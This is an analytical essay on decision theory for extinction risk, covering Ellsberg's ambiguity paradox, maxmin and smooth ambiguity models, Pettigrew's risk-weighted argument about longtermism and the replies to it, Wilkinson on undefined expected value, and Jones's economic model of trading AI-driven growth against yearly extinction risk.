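Daniel Ellsberg's *Risk, Ambiguity, and the Savage Axioms* (1961) describes two urns of 100 balls. One holds 50 red and 50 black balls, and the other holds red and black balls in an unknown ratio. A bet on a colour wins $100 if a ball of that colour is drawn. Most people do not mind which colour they bet on, but for either colour they would rather draw from the known urn. No probabilities fit these choices, because preferring the known urn for both colours implies that red and black each have less than a 50% chance in the unknown urn, yet the two chances must add up to 100%.

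These choices break the axioms from which the statistician Leonard Savage had derived expected utility. Ellsberg found that a number of thoughtful people, including Savage, stood by their choices after seeing the conflict. He used "ambiguity" to mean a quality of the information about probabilities that depends on its amount, type, reliability and unanimity. Ambiguity can be high even when there is plenty of information, if the evidence conflicts. Ellsberg thought that when ambiguity is high, many people act as if the worst outcomes were somewhat more likely than their best estimates.

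The economist Frank Knight held that numerical probabilities do not apply to unique events or to important decisions made once and for all. On his view, the one-shot risk would be the ambiguous one, though a yearly risk of extinction is no easier to measure.

### The same urn every year

Suppose a society draws a ball from the same urn every year, puts it back, and dies out at the first black ball. Its chance of surviving ten draws is one in 1,024 with the known urn and about one in ten with the unknown urn, if every mixture is equally likely (own arithmetic). The unknown urn gives better odds because it may be almost entirely red, and its mixture stays the same every year. Liu and Colman's experiment had no such link between draws.

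An unknown yearly risk works the same way. Suppose the yearly risk of extinction is either 0.01% or 1%, with equal probability, and never changes. The average is 0.505%. The table compares this case with a known yearly risk of 0.505% (own arithmetic).

| Years | Chance of survival if the hazard is 0.01% or 1% | Chance of survival if the hazard is 0.505% |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 99.5% | 99.5% |
| 100 | 68% | 60% |
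| 1,000 | 45% | 0.6% |
| 10,000 | 18% | practically zero |

Over a thousand years, a society has a 90% chance of survival with the low hazard and almost none with the high hazard, so the average is about 45%. Using the average hazard instead gives 0.6%, because that calculation assumes the hazard is redrawn every year, in which case no society could keep the low hazard for a thousand years. With a common-cause risk like this one, the same hazard applies every year, so there is a 50% chance that the society stays fairly safe throughout.

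The common cause also widens the spread of possible lifetimes. With a known hazard of 0.505%, a society lasts 198 years on average. With the unknown hazard it lasts 5,050 years on average, averaging 100 years in one case and 10,000 in the other. After the first year, the unknown hazard gives a higher chance of still being alive at every date. Anyone who prefers a longer future to a shorter one should therefore prefer the unknown hazard, even if she is cautious and usually avoids wider spreads.

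In the extreme case, a risk involves no chance and is merely unknown. For example, if a coin has either two heads or two tails and nobody has looked at it, every toss will come out the same, whereas each toss of a fair coin is a matter of chance. Ten independent exposures to a 10% risk add up to a 65% risk. If the 10% only expresses doubt about one fact that settles all ten exposures, the total stays at 10%, and whoever survives the first exposure is safe from the rest (own arithmetic). An unknown yearly hazard lies between pure chance and a merely unknown fact, because it combines doubt about which hazard applies with real chance in every year. The distinction doesn't change the probability of a risk that a society takes only once.

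### Ambiguity aversion as dislike of linked draws

Halevy and Feltkamp (2005), in *A Bayesian Approach to Uncertainty Aversion*, trace the preference for the known urn to links of this kind. Suppose a player draws twice, putting the ball back in between, and wins $100 each time her chosen colour comes up. The known urn gives her nothing with probability 1/4, $100 with probability 1/2 and $200 with probability 1/4. If every mixture is equally likely, the unknown urn gives each result a probability of 1/3. The average is $100 either way, but the unknown urn's results are more spread out, so a risk-averse player who uses ordinary probabilities prefers the known urn.

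Any positive correlation between the draws is enough for this result. The player doesn't need to be sure of a second draw. She is indifferent between the urns if there is only one, so any chance of another makes her prefer the urn with known odds. Halevy and Feltkamp think that people learn to avoid unknown odds because real decisions usually bundle linked risks. For example, a buyer who knows little about a used car may face repairs to several parts at once, since the condition of each depends on how the previous owner treated the car. In their view, people then apply the same rule to a single draw, where it has no benefit.

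Their explanation also limits how strong the aversion should be. With two draws and all mixtures equally likely, a player should prefer the unknown urn to any urn known to contain fewer than 43 balls of her colour, so she should give up at most $16 of an expected $100 to avoid it. If she may bet on red in one draw and black in the other, the unknown urn becomes less risky than the known 50–50 urn, because her chance of exactly one win rises to two-thirds (own arithmetic).

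For extinction, the same argument supports the opposite choice. Winnings from two draws add up, so a link between the draws spreads out the total. A society that dies at the first black ball survives only if both balls are red, and the link raises the chance of that from 1/4 to 1/3. It raises the chance of two black balls by the same amount, but this does no harm because one black ball is already fatal. Halevy and Feltkamp therefore give a good reason to avoid unknown repair bills, and the same reasoning favours an unknown extinction hazard over a known one with the same average.

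People may dislike unknown odds even when the uncertainty can only help them. Jabarian and Lazarus (2023), in *A Two-Ball Ellsberg Paradox*, offered 708 Americans $3 if two balls drawn from the same urn, with replacement, had the same colour. With a known 50:50 urn the chance of a match is 50%. With any other mixture it is higher, for example 52% with 60 red and 40 blue balls. Yet roughly half of the participants valued the known urn more than one with an unknown mixture, and on average people would pay 8.5% more for it. Jabarian and Lazarus tested whether participants had misunderstood the gamble and concluded that this was not the main explanation. Aversion to linked draws cannot explain the result, and neither can most other models of ambiguity aversion. The stakes were only a few dollars, but the result is a reason not to treat a dislike of unknown hazards as a considered judgment about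 danger.

### Maxmin expected utility and the smooth model

The economists Gilboa and Schmeidler proposed the best-known formal rule in 1989. Under maxmin expected utility, the chooser has a set C of probability distributions that she considers possible, and she values an option f at

J(f) = the minimum, over all P in C, of the expected utility of f under P.

She picks the option with the highest such minimum. If she thinks that the unknown urn holds between 40 and 60 red balls, a bet on either colour is worth 40% of the prize to her, and she draws from the known urn. Gilboa and Schmeidler derive the formula from axioms. Under the axiom that produces the caution, someone who is indifferent between two options must like a random mixture of them at least as much as either. For instance, tossing a coin to decide whether to bet on red or black gives an even chance of winning, whatever the unknown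 urn holds.

Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji (2005), in *A Smooth Model of Decision Making under Ambiguity*, use all the distributions instead of only the worst. In the simplest case, the chooser values an option at

V = μ₁φ(EU₁) + μ₂φ(EU₂) + …,

where EU₁ is the option's expected utility if the first distribution is correct and μ₁ is her probability that it is. The function φ expresses her attitude to ambiguity. If φ is a straight line, she maximises ordinary expected utility. If φ flattens out as it rises, a bad distribution costs her more than an equally good one gains her, so she is ambiguity-averse. The model thus separates what she believes (μ) from how she feels about not knowing (φ). As her aversion grows without limit, her choices approach those of maxmin.

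### Unknown risks in the standard choice

In the standard choice with a discount rate of 0.1%, a safe future is worth 1,000 years. Living with the yearly risk is worth 909 years if the hazard is 0.01% and 91 if it is 1%. If the two hazards are equally likely, the average is 500 years, the same as for a hazard known to be 0.1%, so an expected-value maximiser should accept a one-shot risk of up to 50% to avoid the yearly risk. A hazard known to be 0.505%, the mean of the two, would give only 165 years.

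The one-shot risk is now unknown too. In one version it is equally likely to be 5% or 95%, and in another it is equally likely to be 45% or 55%. In the maxmin column, the chooser does not trust the even odds and considers any weighting of the two cases possible. The last column gives values from the smooth model, with the square root as φ, converted back into years (own arithmetic).

| Option | Worth if its risk is low | Worth if its risk is high | Expected value | Maxmin | Smooth model |
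|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Live with the yearly risk of 0.01% or 1% | 909 | 91 | 500 | 91 | 394 |
| Accept a one-shot risk of 5% or 95% | 950 | 50 | 500 | 50 | 359 |
| Accept a one-shot risk of 45% or 55% | 550 | 450 | 500 | 450 | 499 |

An expected-value maximiser is indifferent between all three options. Someone who follows maxmin or the smooth model refuses the first gamble and accepts the second. The maxmin chooser's ranking stays the same if she trusts the odds a little more and considers only weightings between 40% and 60%. If she knew the yearly risk was exactly 0.1%, she would refuse both gambles. Ambiguity aversion favours whichever option is better understood, so it gives no general reason to prefer one-shot risks or recurring ones.

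The maxmin rule can also make a society reckless. With an unknown yearly hazard of up to 1%, the society should, under this rule, accept a known one-shot extinction risk of up to 91% to escape that hazard. This limit rises with the worst hazard in the set of possibilities, reaching 99% if the society adds a hazard of 10% (own arithmetic). Stefánsson calls maxmin arguably too cautious and mentions a version that gives some weight to the best case as well as the worst. If the two weights are equal, all three options in the table tie again. But the formula doesn't specify which hazards belong in the set, and in the standard choice the result depends almost entirely on that decision.

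### What survival teaches

Each year a society survives is evidence that its yearly risk is low. The table starts from even odds that the yearly risk is 0.01% or 1%, and its last column gives the largest one-shot risk an expected-value maximiser should accept (my own arithmetic).

| Years survived | Chance that the hazard is 0.01% | Risk of extinction in the next year | Largest acceptable one-shot risk |
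|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 0.51% | 50% |
| 100 | 73% | 0.28% | 31% |
| 200 | 88% | 0.13% | 19% |
| 500 | 99% | 0.02% | 10% |

The hazard is constant, but what the society should believe about it changes. *On the Smooth Ambiguity Model* (Klibanoff, Marinacci and Mukerji, 2012) describes learning in general this way, with beliefs concentrating on the true value as observations accumulate.

If survival is the only evidence and the one-shot risk stays the same, the society should gamble either now or never. Surviving longer lowers its estimate of the yearly risk and makes the gamble less attractive, so a plan to wait a century and then gamble is never best. Waiting can be best if the society also learns in other ways, for example from near misses that raise its estimate of the yearly risk. Philosophers disagree about how much survival proves, given that nobody can observe their own extinction.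 This disagreement does not affect the comparison of plans, because the society can compare them at the start using only its chances of reaching each date.

A society has to learn about a one-shot gamble before taking it, because the outcome comes too late to inform the decision. If it could find out at once whether the one-shot risk was 5% or 95%, it would gamble in the first case and keep the yearly risk in the second. Its prospects would then be worth 725 years instead of 500. If the inquiry took fifty years, they would still be worth 634, even with a 20% chance that extinction came first. If the one-shot risk were instead either 45% or 55%, an immediate answer would add only 25 years (own arithmetic). An expected-value maximiser therefore has a strong reason to investigate a poorly understood gamble before taking it, even if it is not averse to ambiguity.

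### Refusing to be told

An ambiguity-averse person may not want to investigate the yearly risk. In *The Ambiguity Aversion Literature*, Al-Najjar and Weinstein (2009) object that treating ambiguity-averse choices as rational leads to behaviour most economists would call absurd, including avoiding information and responding to irrelevant sunk costs.

Another of Ellsberg's urns shows how this happens. It holds 30 red balls and 60 that are black or yellow in an unknown ratio. A maxmin chooser who considers every ratio possible can win $100 by betting on "black or yellow" or on "red or yellow". She values the first bet at $67 and the second at $33, so she takes the first. Then someone offers to tell her whether the drawn ball is yellow and to let her change her bet. If it is not yellow, the chance of black could be zero, while the chance of red is at least a third, so she would switch to "red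 or yellow". Accepting the offer would therefore leave her with the bet she valued at $33. Foreseeing this, she would pay up to $33 not to be told (own arithmetic).

She has the same problem of time inconsistency that led Samuelson's colleague to pay to bind himself. A resolute chooser could listen to the answer and stay with black, but her choice between red and black would then depend on whether yellow would have paid, even though she knows the ball is not yellow. This is close to the sensitivity to sunk costs that Al-Najjar and Weinstein criticise. Siniscalchi, in *Two out of three ain't bad*, replies that such behaviour results from trade-offs that arise naturally under ambiguity. Although this may excuse a gambler who avoids a hint about a coloured ball, it is a poor defence for a society that declines to find out how dangerous its options are.

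The inconsistency does not arise when only the yearly hazard is unknown. Every plan that involves living with the yearly risk does worse if the hazard is higher, so the worst case is always the one that gives the most weight to a 1% hazard. A maxmin society then acts like an expected-value maximiser who started with that weight. But if the highest weight it considers is 100%, survival never lowers that weight, and after 500 safe years it still treats the hazard as 1%. If the highest weight is 90%, 500 safe years lower it to 6% (own arithmetic).

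### The outcome and the difference made

Greaves and the philosopher William MacAskill distinguish ambiguity about outcomes from ambiguity about the difference one makes. The two can lead to opposite decisions in the standard choice. In the table, a maxmin society compared outcomes and accepted the gamble at 45% or 55% because its worst outcome, 450 years, was better than the worst outcome of the yearly risk. Suppose the society instead considers how much the gamble would change, with the yearly risk as the baseline. If the two unknowns can combine in any way, the gamble might gain or lose 459 years, while keeping the yearly risk is certain to change nothing. A society that applies maxmin to the difference therefore refuses the gamble (own arithmetic).

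Someone who cares about how the future goes has a reason to compare outcomes. Comparing the difference each option makes suits someone who cares about not causing a disaster, but its result depends on what counts as doing nothing. If a previous government had already scheduled the same gamble, cancelling it would be the action with uncertain effects, and under this rule the society should let the gamble go ahead.

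## Pettigrew's argument about long bad futures

Extinction has been the worst possible outcome in every version of the standard choice so far, but a permanent worldwide tyranny could be worse. If most lives under it held more suffering than happiness, every further century would make total welfare worse. A theory that gives extra weight to the worst outcomes would then give that weight to the long bad future, and extinction would rank somewhere in the middle.

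The philosopher Richard Pettigrew (2022) built an argument on this possibility in *Should longtermists recommend hastening extinction rather than delaying it?*, which *The Monist* published in 2024. The paper addresses longtermism, the view that the most urgent priorities are to give humanity a long future and to make it a good one. Pettigrew grants longtermists that the best future is the one with the greatest total of happiness minus suffering, and changes only the decision theory.

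### Four futures and three options

A donor with a large sum can do nothing, give to the Happy Future Fund, which works to prevent extinction, or give to the Quiet End Foundation, an imaginary charity that works towards a peaceful and painless end to humanity. Pettigrew's unit of value is one year of an extraordinarily happy life. Ten billion people living such lives for a billion years are worth 10¹⁹ units, and the same number living in misery for as long are worth −10¹⁹. This report calculated the last two columns of the table, which are in trillions of units, and the final one uses r(x) = x¹·⁵.

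| Future | Value | Probability if the donor does nothing | Contribution to expected value | Contribution to REU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Long and happy | 10¹⁹ | 1 in 100,000 | 100 | 0.32 |
| Middling | 10¹¹ | about 99% | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Extinction within a century | 10⁴ | 1% | about 0 | about 0 |
| Long and miserable | −10¹⁹ | 1 in 10 million | −1 | −1.5 |
| Total | | | 99 | −1.1 |

A gift to either charity changes the probability of extinction by one in 100,000, and the other three probabilities rise or fall in proportion. A gift to the Happy Future Fund raises expected value by about a billion units. Pettigrew compares this with saving a hundred young children from a fatal illness, which would add about 7,000 years of life.

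Under REU the same gift adds 4.8 million units through the long happy future and 1.5 million through the middling one, but it takes away 15.2 million through the long miserable one, for a net loss of about 9 million. The Quiet End Foundation gains as much as the Fund loses, so REU ranks the Foundation first, doing nothing second and the Fund last. This order holds for any exponent above about 1.41 (own arithmetic). An exponent of 1.5 is not extreme. In Pettigrew's example, a birdwatcher with that attitude would rather see 72 new species for certain than have an 80% chance of seeing 100.

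When survival and extinction were the only outcomes, a risk-averse chooser always preferred the option with the higher chance of survival. In Pettigrew's argument she would give money to lower that chance, because survival now leads to either the best outcome or the worst, while extinction is a safe result with a value close to zero. Her risk aversion raises the weight of the long miserable future by half and cuts the weight of the long happy future to about 1/316 of its probability. The cut accounts for most of the effect, since the extra weight on misery alone would barely reduce a total of 99 trillion.

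### The premises

Pettigrew's argument has four premises:

1. The morally right choice is the one that the correct decision theory requires, given some attitudes of the chooser's own and some that morality sets.
2. Risk-weighted expected utility is the correct decision theory.
3. The chooser should use her own probabilities and her own attitude to risk, if they are reasonable, but should value outcomes as morality does.
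4. As things stand, a moderately risk-averse person who does this gets the highest REU by giving to the Quiet End Foundation.

So this is the right gift for anyone moderately averse to risk. Pettigrew then extends the conclusion to everyone by changing the third premise. Under the new premise, the chooser must use an attitude to risk that combines the attitudes of everyone affected and gives more weight to the cautious ones. He supports this with a case about eight roped climbers. Their leader must decide, without consulting them, whether to attempt a dangerous stretch where one fall would badly injure them all. Five would go on and three would turn back, and Pettigrew thinks she should turn back.

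Pettigrew adapts this idea from Buchak, who holds that someone choosing for a stranger should assume the most cautious reasonable attitude to risk. He finds that rule too strict, so he would let evidence about people's attitudes count and applies the rule only where someone might be harmed.

Pettigrew does not recommend extinction. He expects many readers to conclude that the longtermist's ethics must be wrong, says he does not know what to conclude himself, and hopes that nobody will redirect their giving because of the paper. He challenges people who accept total happiness as the goal and assume that maximising its expected value is the only way to pursue it.

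### How much depends on the numbers

Pettigrew's result holds for the other probabilities of extinction and sizes of gift he tests. It is more sensitive to the value of the long happy future. At an exponent of 1.5, it reverses if that future is worth nearly three times as much as he assumed (Pettigrew puts the factor at 2.5), perhaps because art and science have value beyond the pleasure they give.

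The probability of the long miserable future matters even more. If it is one in a billion instead of one in ten million, even a chooser with r(x) = x¹⁰⁰ should give to the Happy Future Fund, because the middling future is nearly certain and no plausible amount of caution makes it negligible (own arithmetic). Nobody has evidence that could distinguish between these two probabilities.

The extension to everyone has a further weakness. To illustrate how a group's attitudes might be combined, Pettigrew suggests a weighted average of its members' risk functions. Suppose that most members have r(x) = x¹·⁵ but that risk-neutral members carry 1% of the weight. The group's function then gives the long happy future at least 1% of its full weight, which is worth a trillion units, so the group prefers to prevent extinction (own arithmetic). Because a few risk-neutral people can determine the group's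 preference under this method even when most members are cautious, Pettigrew would need a different way of combining attitudes to reach his conclusion.

### Reducing the bad future directly

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh (2024), in *Risk, Non-Identity, and Extinction*, reply that a person who fears a long miserable future has better options than extinction. She could work against the causes of such a future, such as permanent totalitarianism. Shifting a given amount of probability from a miserable future to a good or middling one is better than shifting it to extinction, whatever her attitude to risk.

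Pettigrew's own figures support Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's reply. The Quiet End Foundation adds about ten million times as much probability to extinction as it removes from the miserable future. A charity that directly reduced the probability of the miserable future by the same amount would be worth 15 million units to the cautious donor, compared with 9 million from the Foundation (own arithmetic). The reply depends on such a charity being about as effective as the Foundation, and Kowalczyk and Venkatesh grant that threats of this kind are hard to eliminate for good.

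They also doubt that anyone could bring about extinction without raising the risk of misery. The founder of the Voluntary Human Extinction Movement admits that its plan would need everyone to comply. Other routes, such as war, could leave survivors in a worse world. If even one part in 17 million of the probability moved by the Foundation went to the miserable future instead of extinction, the cautious donor would no longer want to support it (own arithmetic).

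Kowalczyk and Venkatesh do find one strange consequence of REU, which is that the chance to avoid a bad gamble can make a chooser's prospects worse. Suppose two planets will both become utopias, worth 100 each, with probability 70%, or both become dystopias, worth −100 each, with probability 30%. With r(x) = x², the gamble on one planet is worth −2, so the chooser prefers extinction, which is worth 0. If humanity ends itself now, the other planet still faces the gamble, which is worth −2. If humanity waits, there is a 50% chance that it will develop the means to prevent civilisation on the other planet as well. Waiting is worth −15.5, because the new middle outcome takes more weight from utopia than from dystopia.

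This depends on how she handles a sequence of choices. The score of −15.5 applies if she judges by final probabilities but expects to act on whatever she prefers later. A resolute chooser could wait and plan to leave the other planet alone, which scores −2, the same as acting now. A chooser who works backwards from the last stage values waiting at −1.5 and prefers it to acting now (own arithmetic).

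### Whose attitude to risk?

Kowalczyk and Venkatesh also deny that other people's attitudes to risk should bind us. If such an attitude is only a person's judgment about how to pursue her goals, we learn little from it about what is good for her, and only her elected representative or legal proxy has much reason to follow it. They explain the climbers' case by a duty not to expose people to serious harm without their consent. This duty also fits the common view that a doctor may perform a risky but worthwhile operation on a consenting patient without knowing how cautious the patient is.

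The difficulty grows when a choice affects who will exist. In one of Kowalczyk and Venkatesh's examples, a woman can have a child in her twenties, who is equally likely to be very happy or very unhappy and will grow up cautious. Or she can have a different child in her thirties, who is certain to be merely satisfied and will grow up to love risk. The cautious child's attitude favours the certain outcome and the risk-loving child's favours the gamble, so whichever child she has, by that child's standard she should have had the other. Pettigrew's rule for such cases is to refuse a risk if every population that might exist would refuse it, but Kowalczyk and Venkatesh think this condition will rarely hold.

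Andreas Mogensen's *Respect for others' risk attitudes and the long-run future* (2024) distinguishes two ways to choose for a group. One is to add up everyone's welfare in each outcome and then apply a risk function to the totals, as Pettigrew does. The other is to work out what the gamble is worth to each person, given that person's caution, and add up the results.

An example in Mogensen's 2022 working paper of the same title shows the difference. Two people can each have a welfare of 5 for certain, or they can toss a coin that gives one of them 11 and the other nothing. Total welfare is 10 without the toss and 11 with it, however the coin lands, so Pettigrew's method favours the toss. But if both people have r(x) = x², the toss is worth only 2.75 to each of them, and both would refuse it. Pettigrew's method overrules them both, which is an odd way to respect their attitudes. Adding up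 what the gamble is worth to each person respects those attitudes, but it can favour an option that is certain to produce less total welfare. The total utilitarians whom Pettigrew addresses cannot accept that.

The person-by-person method also fails when the population varies, because a gamble has no defined worth to someone who does not exist in some of its outcomes. Mogensen considers a repair that calculates what the gamble is worth to each member of a possible population if that population exists, adds up the results, and applies a risk function across the possible populations. In his example, the value of a gamble over three equally likely states falls from 6.67 to 4.55 when one extra person with a life worth living is added in one state. The addition harms nobody. The value falls because two states now contain the same population, so the procedure merges them and applies risk aversion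 twice.

Counting only people who are certain to exist would avoid the problem, but it would leave out nearly everyone in the long-run future. Mogensen concludes that no known principle both respects people's attitudes to risk and gives acceptable results when the population varies. This is a strong objection to extending the argument to everyone, but it doesn't apply to a donor who acts on her own risk aversion. The better replies to her are the direct one and the doubts about the numbers.

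### When expected value is undefined

Longtermists may also have trouble with expected value itself, because Wilkinson argues in *The Unexpected Value of the Future* (2026) that the total value of the future may have no expected value.

Pettigrew begins with the Pasadena game, in which someone tosses a coin until it lands heads. The payoffs alternate between gains and losses, and they grow so fast that multiplying each by its probability gives 1, −1/2, 1/3, −1/4 and so on. Added in that order, these terms total about 0.69. Taking two gains for every loss gives about 1.04 (own arithmetic), and other orders can give any total. Since no order is the right one, the game has no expected value.

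Wilkinson argues that the far future may be similar. In his model, civilisation spreads into separate clusters that the expansion of the universe eventually puts out of each other's reach. Each cluster may die out, but it is at least as likely to found another. The total number of years across all clusters then has a very long-tailed distribution, and those years may be good or bad. He represents this with a gamble he calls the Aquila game, in which the chance of a future at least as good as a given level only about halves each time that level quadruples, and likewise for bad futures. The good futures therefore contribute plus infinity to the expected value and the bad futures minus infinity.

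A yearly risk that could strike every cluster at once would not remove the problem, because such a risk might be physically impossible. The same uncertainty about this applies to every year, so it does not compound over time. If there is any chance of the Aquila game, however small, no option has an expected value, and expected value theory alone cannot rank any two options.

This looks like an argument for risk-sensitive theories. A utility function that flattens quickly enough for both very good and very bad futures gives every option a finite value. The cube root flattens quickly enough, but the square root does not (own arithmetic). Unlike ordinary caution, such a function makes a chooser reckless about bad futures, because it treats an extremely miserable future as not much worse than a very miserable one.

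Ordinary cautious risk weighting makes matters worse. With r(x) = x³, the good side of the Aquila game becomes finite while the bad side stays infinite, so every option with any chance of the game is worth minus infinity. With r(x) = x¹·⁵, both sides stay infinite (own arithmetic). Wilkinson shows that REU can handle the game if it treats the good and bad halves separately and gives less weight to both tails, but he admits that REU's supporters may find this ad hoc. This change also discounts tiny chances of enormous misery, to which Pettigrew's donor gives extra weight.

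Wilkinson's own solution keeps risk neutrality. He ranks a gamble's outcomes from worst to best, removes an equal share of probability from each end, averages the rest, and takes the limit as the removed shares shrink to zero. This gives the symmetric Aquila game a value of zero. Reducing extinction risk is then good if the far future is more likely to be good than bad, harmful if it is more likely to be bad, and neutral if the chances are equal.

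The method's drawbacks are that it violates the independence axiom of expected utility and that, where good futures are more likely, it ranks even the slightest increase in their probability above any finite benefit to people alive now. Wilkinson concludes that risk sensitivity may be unnecessary, though he allows that his method could fail under more complicated models of the future, reviving the argument for risk sensitivity.

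### The outcome at the bottom of the ranking

The standard choice assumed that each year of survival is good. Suppose instead that failure of the one-shot gamble brings an endless miserable future, with each year worth −1. With a yearly risk of 0.1% and a discount rate of 0.1%, the largest acceptable risk of failure falls from 50% to 25% for an expected-value maximiser, and from 42% to 18% for a risk-averse chooser with r(x) = x². In both cases, the risk-averse chooser accepts less risk than the expected-value maximiser.

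Now suppose that failure brings extinction, as in the original choice, but one unknown fact determines whether all the years of survival will be good or bad, whichever option the society takes. The table gives the one-shot risks that each chooser accepts (own arithmetic).

| Chance that the years of survival are bad | Expected value accepts a risk | REU with r(x) = x² accepts a risk |
|---|---|---|
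| 0% | below 50% | below 42% |
| 20% | below 50% | below 35% |
| 30% | below 50% | below 19% or above 77% |
| 40% | below 50% | above 63% |

The expected-value maximiser's limit stays the same because the chance of bad years reduces the value of both options by the same proportion. The cautious chooser's limit falls at first because a successful gamble now leads to a longer future that may be bad. At a 30% chance of bad years, living with the yearly risk is worth less to her than extinction, so a gamble that is very likely to fail becomes attractive because it will probably cause extinction. At 40%, she refuses a gamble with a 10% chance of extinction but accepts one with a 90% chance.

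## Economic growth bought with a yearly extinction risk

In the standard choice, the yearly risk brings no benefits, but a society may also accept a yearly risk because something good comes with it. In *The A.I. Dilemma*, Jones (2023), who also developed the Russian roulette model, asks how long to run an AI that speeds up economic growth if each year of running it carries the same chance of human extinction.

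### When to switch the AI off

Jones's planner chooses T, the number of years the AI runs. Consumption per person grows at the rate g in that time, from c₀ to c₀e^(gT), and then stays there for ever. The yearly risk is δ, so the chance of surviving is e^(−δT). With N people, a discount rate ρ and a utility of zero for being dead, the planner maximises

EU = e^(−δT) × (N/ρ) × u(c₀e^(gT)).

For simplicity, Jones lets all the growth and all the risk arrive at once. N and ρ then scale the value of every plan equally, so they don't affect the best T.

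One more year raises consumption by the proportion g and adds a chance δ of losing everything. The planner should stop when

v(c) = g/δ, where v(c) = u(c) / (u′(c) × c).

Here v(c) is the value of a year of life, measured in years of consumption. Jones puts it at about 6 for Americans today, because a year of life is worth around $250,000 and consumption per person is around $40,000 a year. He assumes that the AI raises growth to 10% a year and tries yearly risks of 1% and 2%, which he says he made up. At 2%, g/δ is 5, and v(c) is already higher than that, so the planner never switches the AI on. At 1%, she runs it until v(c) reaches 10.

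### A ceiling on the value of consumption

How soon she stops depends on γ, the coefficient of relative risk aversion, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value. With today's consumption set to 1, Jones's utility function is 6 + ln c when γ is 1 and 7 − 1/c when γ is 2, so both give a utility of 6 today.

With log utility, v(c) reaches 10 only when consumption is 55 times its current level. That takes 40 years and carries a cumulative extinction risk of 33%. The planner accepts this risk because a 67% chance of a utility of 10 gives an expected utility of 6.7, which is more than her current 6.

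When γ is 2, utility can never exceed 7. Even infinite consumption would make life only a sixth better than today, so no increase in consumption is worth an extinction risk above one in seven (own arithmetic). The planner stops after 4.5 years, with consumption up 57% and a cumulative risk of 4%. When γ is 3, she stops after 2.4 years.

The gap widens as the AI gets safer. For growth of 10%, the table shows how long each planner runs the AI and the cumulative risk she takes. All rows except the first two are my own arithmetic.

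| Yearly risk | γ = 1 (log utility) | γ = 2 | γ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | never | never | never |
| 1% | 40 years, 33% | 4.5 years, 4% | 2.4 years, 2% |
| 0.5% | 140 years, 50% | 11 years, 5% | 6 years, 3% |
| 0.1% | 940 years, 61% | 27 years, 3% | 14 years, 1% |

A lower yearly risk makes the log planner run the AI for so much longer that extinction becomes more likely. As the yearly risk approaches zero, her cumulative risk approaches 63%. When γ is 2, the cumulative risk never exceeds about 5.4%.

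The evidence on γ does not settle which planner is more like us. Trammell and Aschenbrenner use 1.5, which they describe as a central estimate from macroeconomics. The economist Danial Lashkari, in his conference slides on Jones's work, *Discussion of “How Much Should We Spend to Reduce AI's Existential Risk?”*, instead starts from studies of how much more people pay for safety as they grow richer, which imply a γ between 0.3 and 0.8.

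When γ is below 1, v(c) falls as consumption grows. If γ is 0.5 and the yearly risk is 1%, another year of growth is always worth the risk, so the planner never stops and extinction is eventually certain, as in Cowen's game. At a yearly risk of 2%, she refuses a single year but prefers twelve years to none, much like Samuelson's colleague (own arithmetic). Jones focuses on values above 1 partly because, with γ at 1 or below, the planner would accept any risk short of certain extinction for infinite consumption. He rightly finds that unappealing, but that doesn't establish the value of γ.

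The higher values of γ also imply that life at very low consumption is worse than death. When γ is 2, utility is negative below a seventh of average American consumption, or about $5,700 a year (own arithmetic). A large part of humanity lives on less than that and does not consider it worse than death. The function fits Americans at their present income but is unreliable far from that level.

### When the AI also makes people live longer

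Jones's second model replaces the yearly risk with a one-shot risk that society takes when it adopts AI. Without AI, consumption grows by 2% a year and 1% of people die each year. With AI, either growth rises to 10% a year or consumption immediately becomes infinite, which Jones calls a singularity. Ordinary mortality either stays the same or halves, which would double life expectancy to 200 years. The table gives the largest one-shot extinction risk the planner should accept.

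| γ | 10% growth, same mortality | 10% growth, mortality halved | Singularity, same mortality | Singularity, mortality halved |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.01 | 35% | 57% | 93% | 95% |
| 2 | 4.9% | 29% | 7.1% | 30% |
| 3 | 1.9% | 26.5% | 2.6% | 27% |

When γ is 2 or 3, halving mortality matters far more than infinite consumption, because extra consumption can raise utility only up to a ceiling that doesn't limit the value of extra years of life. Jones describes mortality gains as "in the same units" as extinction risk.

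The formula for the standard choice, p < h/(h + d), explains the size of the effect. Jones's planner adds up the welfare of everyone alive, so a death rate reduces the value of the future just as a yearly extinction risk does. The AI cuts the yearly death rate by 0.5 percentage points (h), and the remaining mortality and impatience together act as a discount rate of 1.5% (d). The formula therefore gives a limit of 25%, and higher consumption adds the few percentage points above that (own arithmetic).

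Caring more about the future therefore lowers the acceptable risk if mortality stays the same, but raises it if mortality halves. In the first case, a lower discount rate reduces the acceptable risk towards zero, because more is at stake and the gain in consumption is bounded. In the second, the planner accepts a risk of about 91% when the remaining discount rate is 0.05%.

Jones admits that his planner treats the death of 10% of the population as equivalent to a 10% chance of extinction, and that many people would not. The two are equivalent only because births in the model are proportional to the population, so humanity never makes up the loss.

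### Caution about risk or lack of appetite

Economists call γ a coefficient of risk aversion, but Jones's cautious planner rejects growth that carries an extinction risk because extra consumption adds little to her utility, not because she gives bad outcomes extra weight.

In the standard choice, the options differ only in how many years of life they offer. If consumption is constant, γ cancels out, so planners with a γ of 1 and a γ of 3 both accept a one-shot risk of up to 50% when the yearly risk and the discount rate are both 0.1% (own arithmetic).

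Risk-weighted expected utility reweights the probabilities instead. A planner with r(x) = x² treats the yearly risk as twice as large, so even with log utility she never switches on the AI, whereas an expected-utility maximiser with the same utility function would run it for 40 years. When γ is 2 and growth is 10%, risk weighting lowers the highest acceptable one-shot risk from 4.9% to 2.5% if mortality stays the same, and from 29% to 16% if it halves (own arithmetic).

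A Kelly bettor refuses any chance of losing everything, but the planner with log utility in Jones's model accepts a one-in-three chance of extinction. This is because Jones sets the utility of death at zero, only six units below the utility of life today.

### Ordinary growth and pauses

In Jones's first model, the economy permanently stops growing once the planner switches off the AI. Tom Houlden's post *'The AI Dilemma: Growth vs Existential Risk'* (2024) extends Jones's paper by letting the economy keep growing by 2% a year and spreading the risk over time. With nearly logarithmic utility, the planner now runs the AI for 15 years instead of 37. When γ is 2, she never switches it on unless she discounts the future by more than 7% a year (own arithmetic), because ordinary growth will bring her close to the ceiling on utility anyway.

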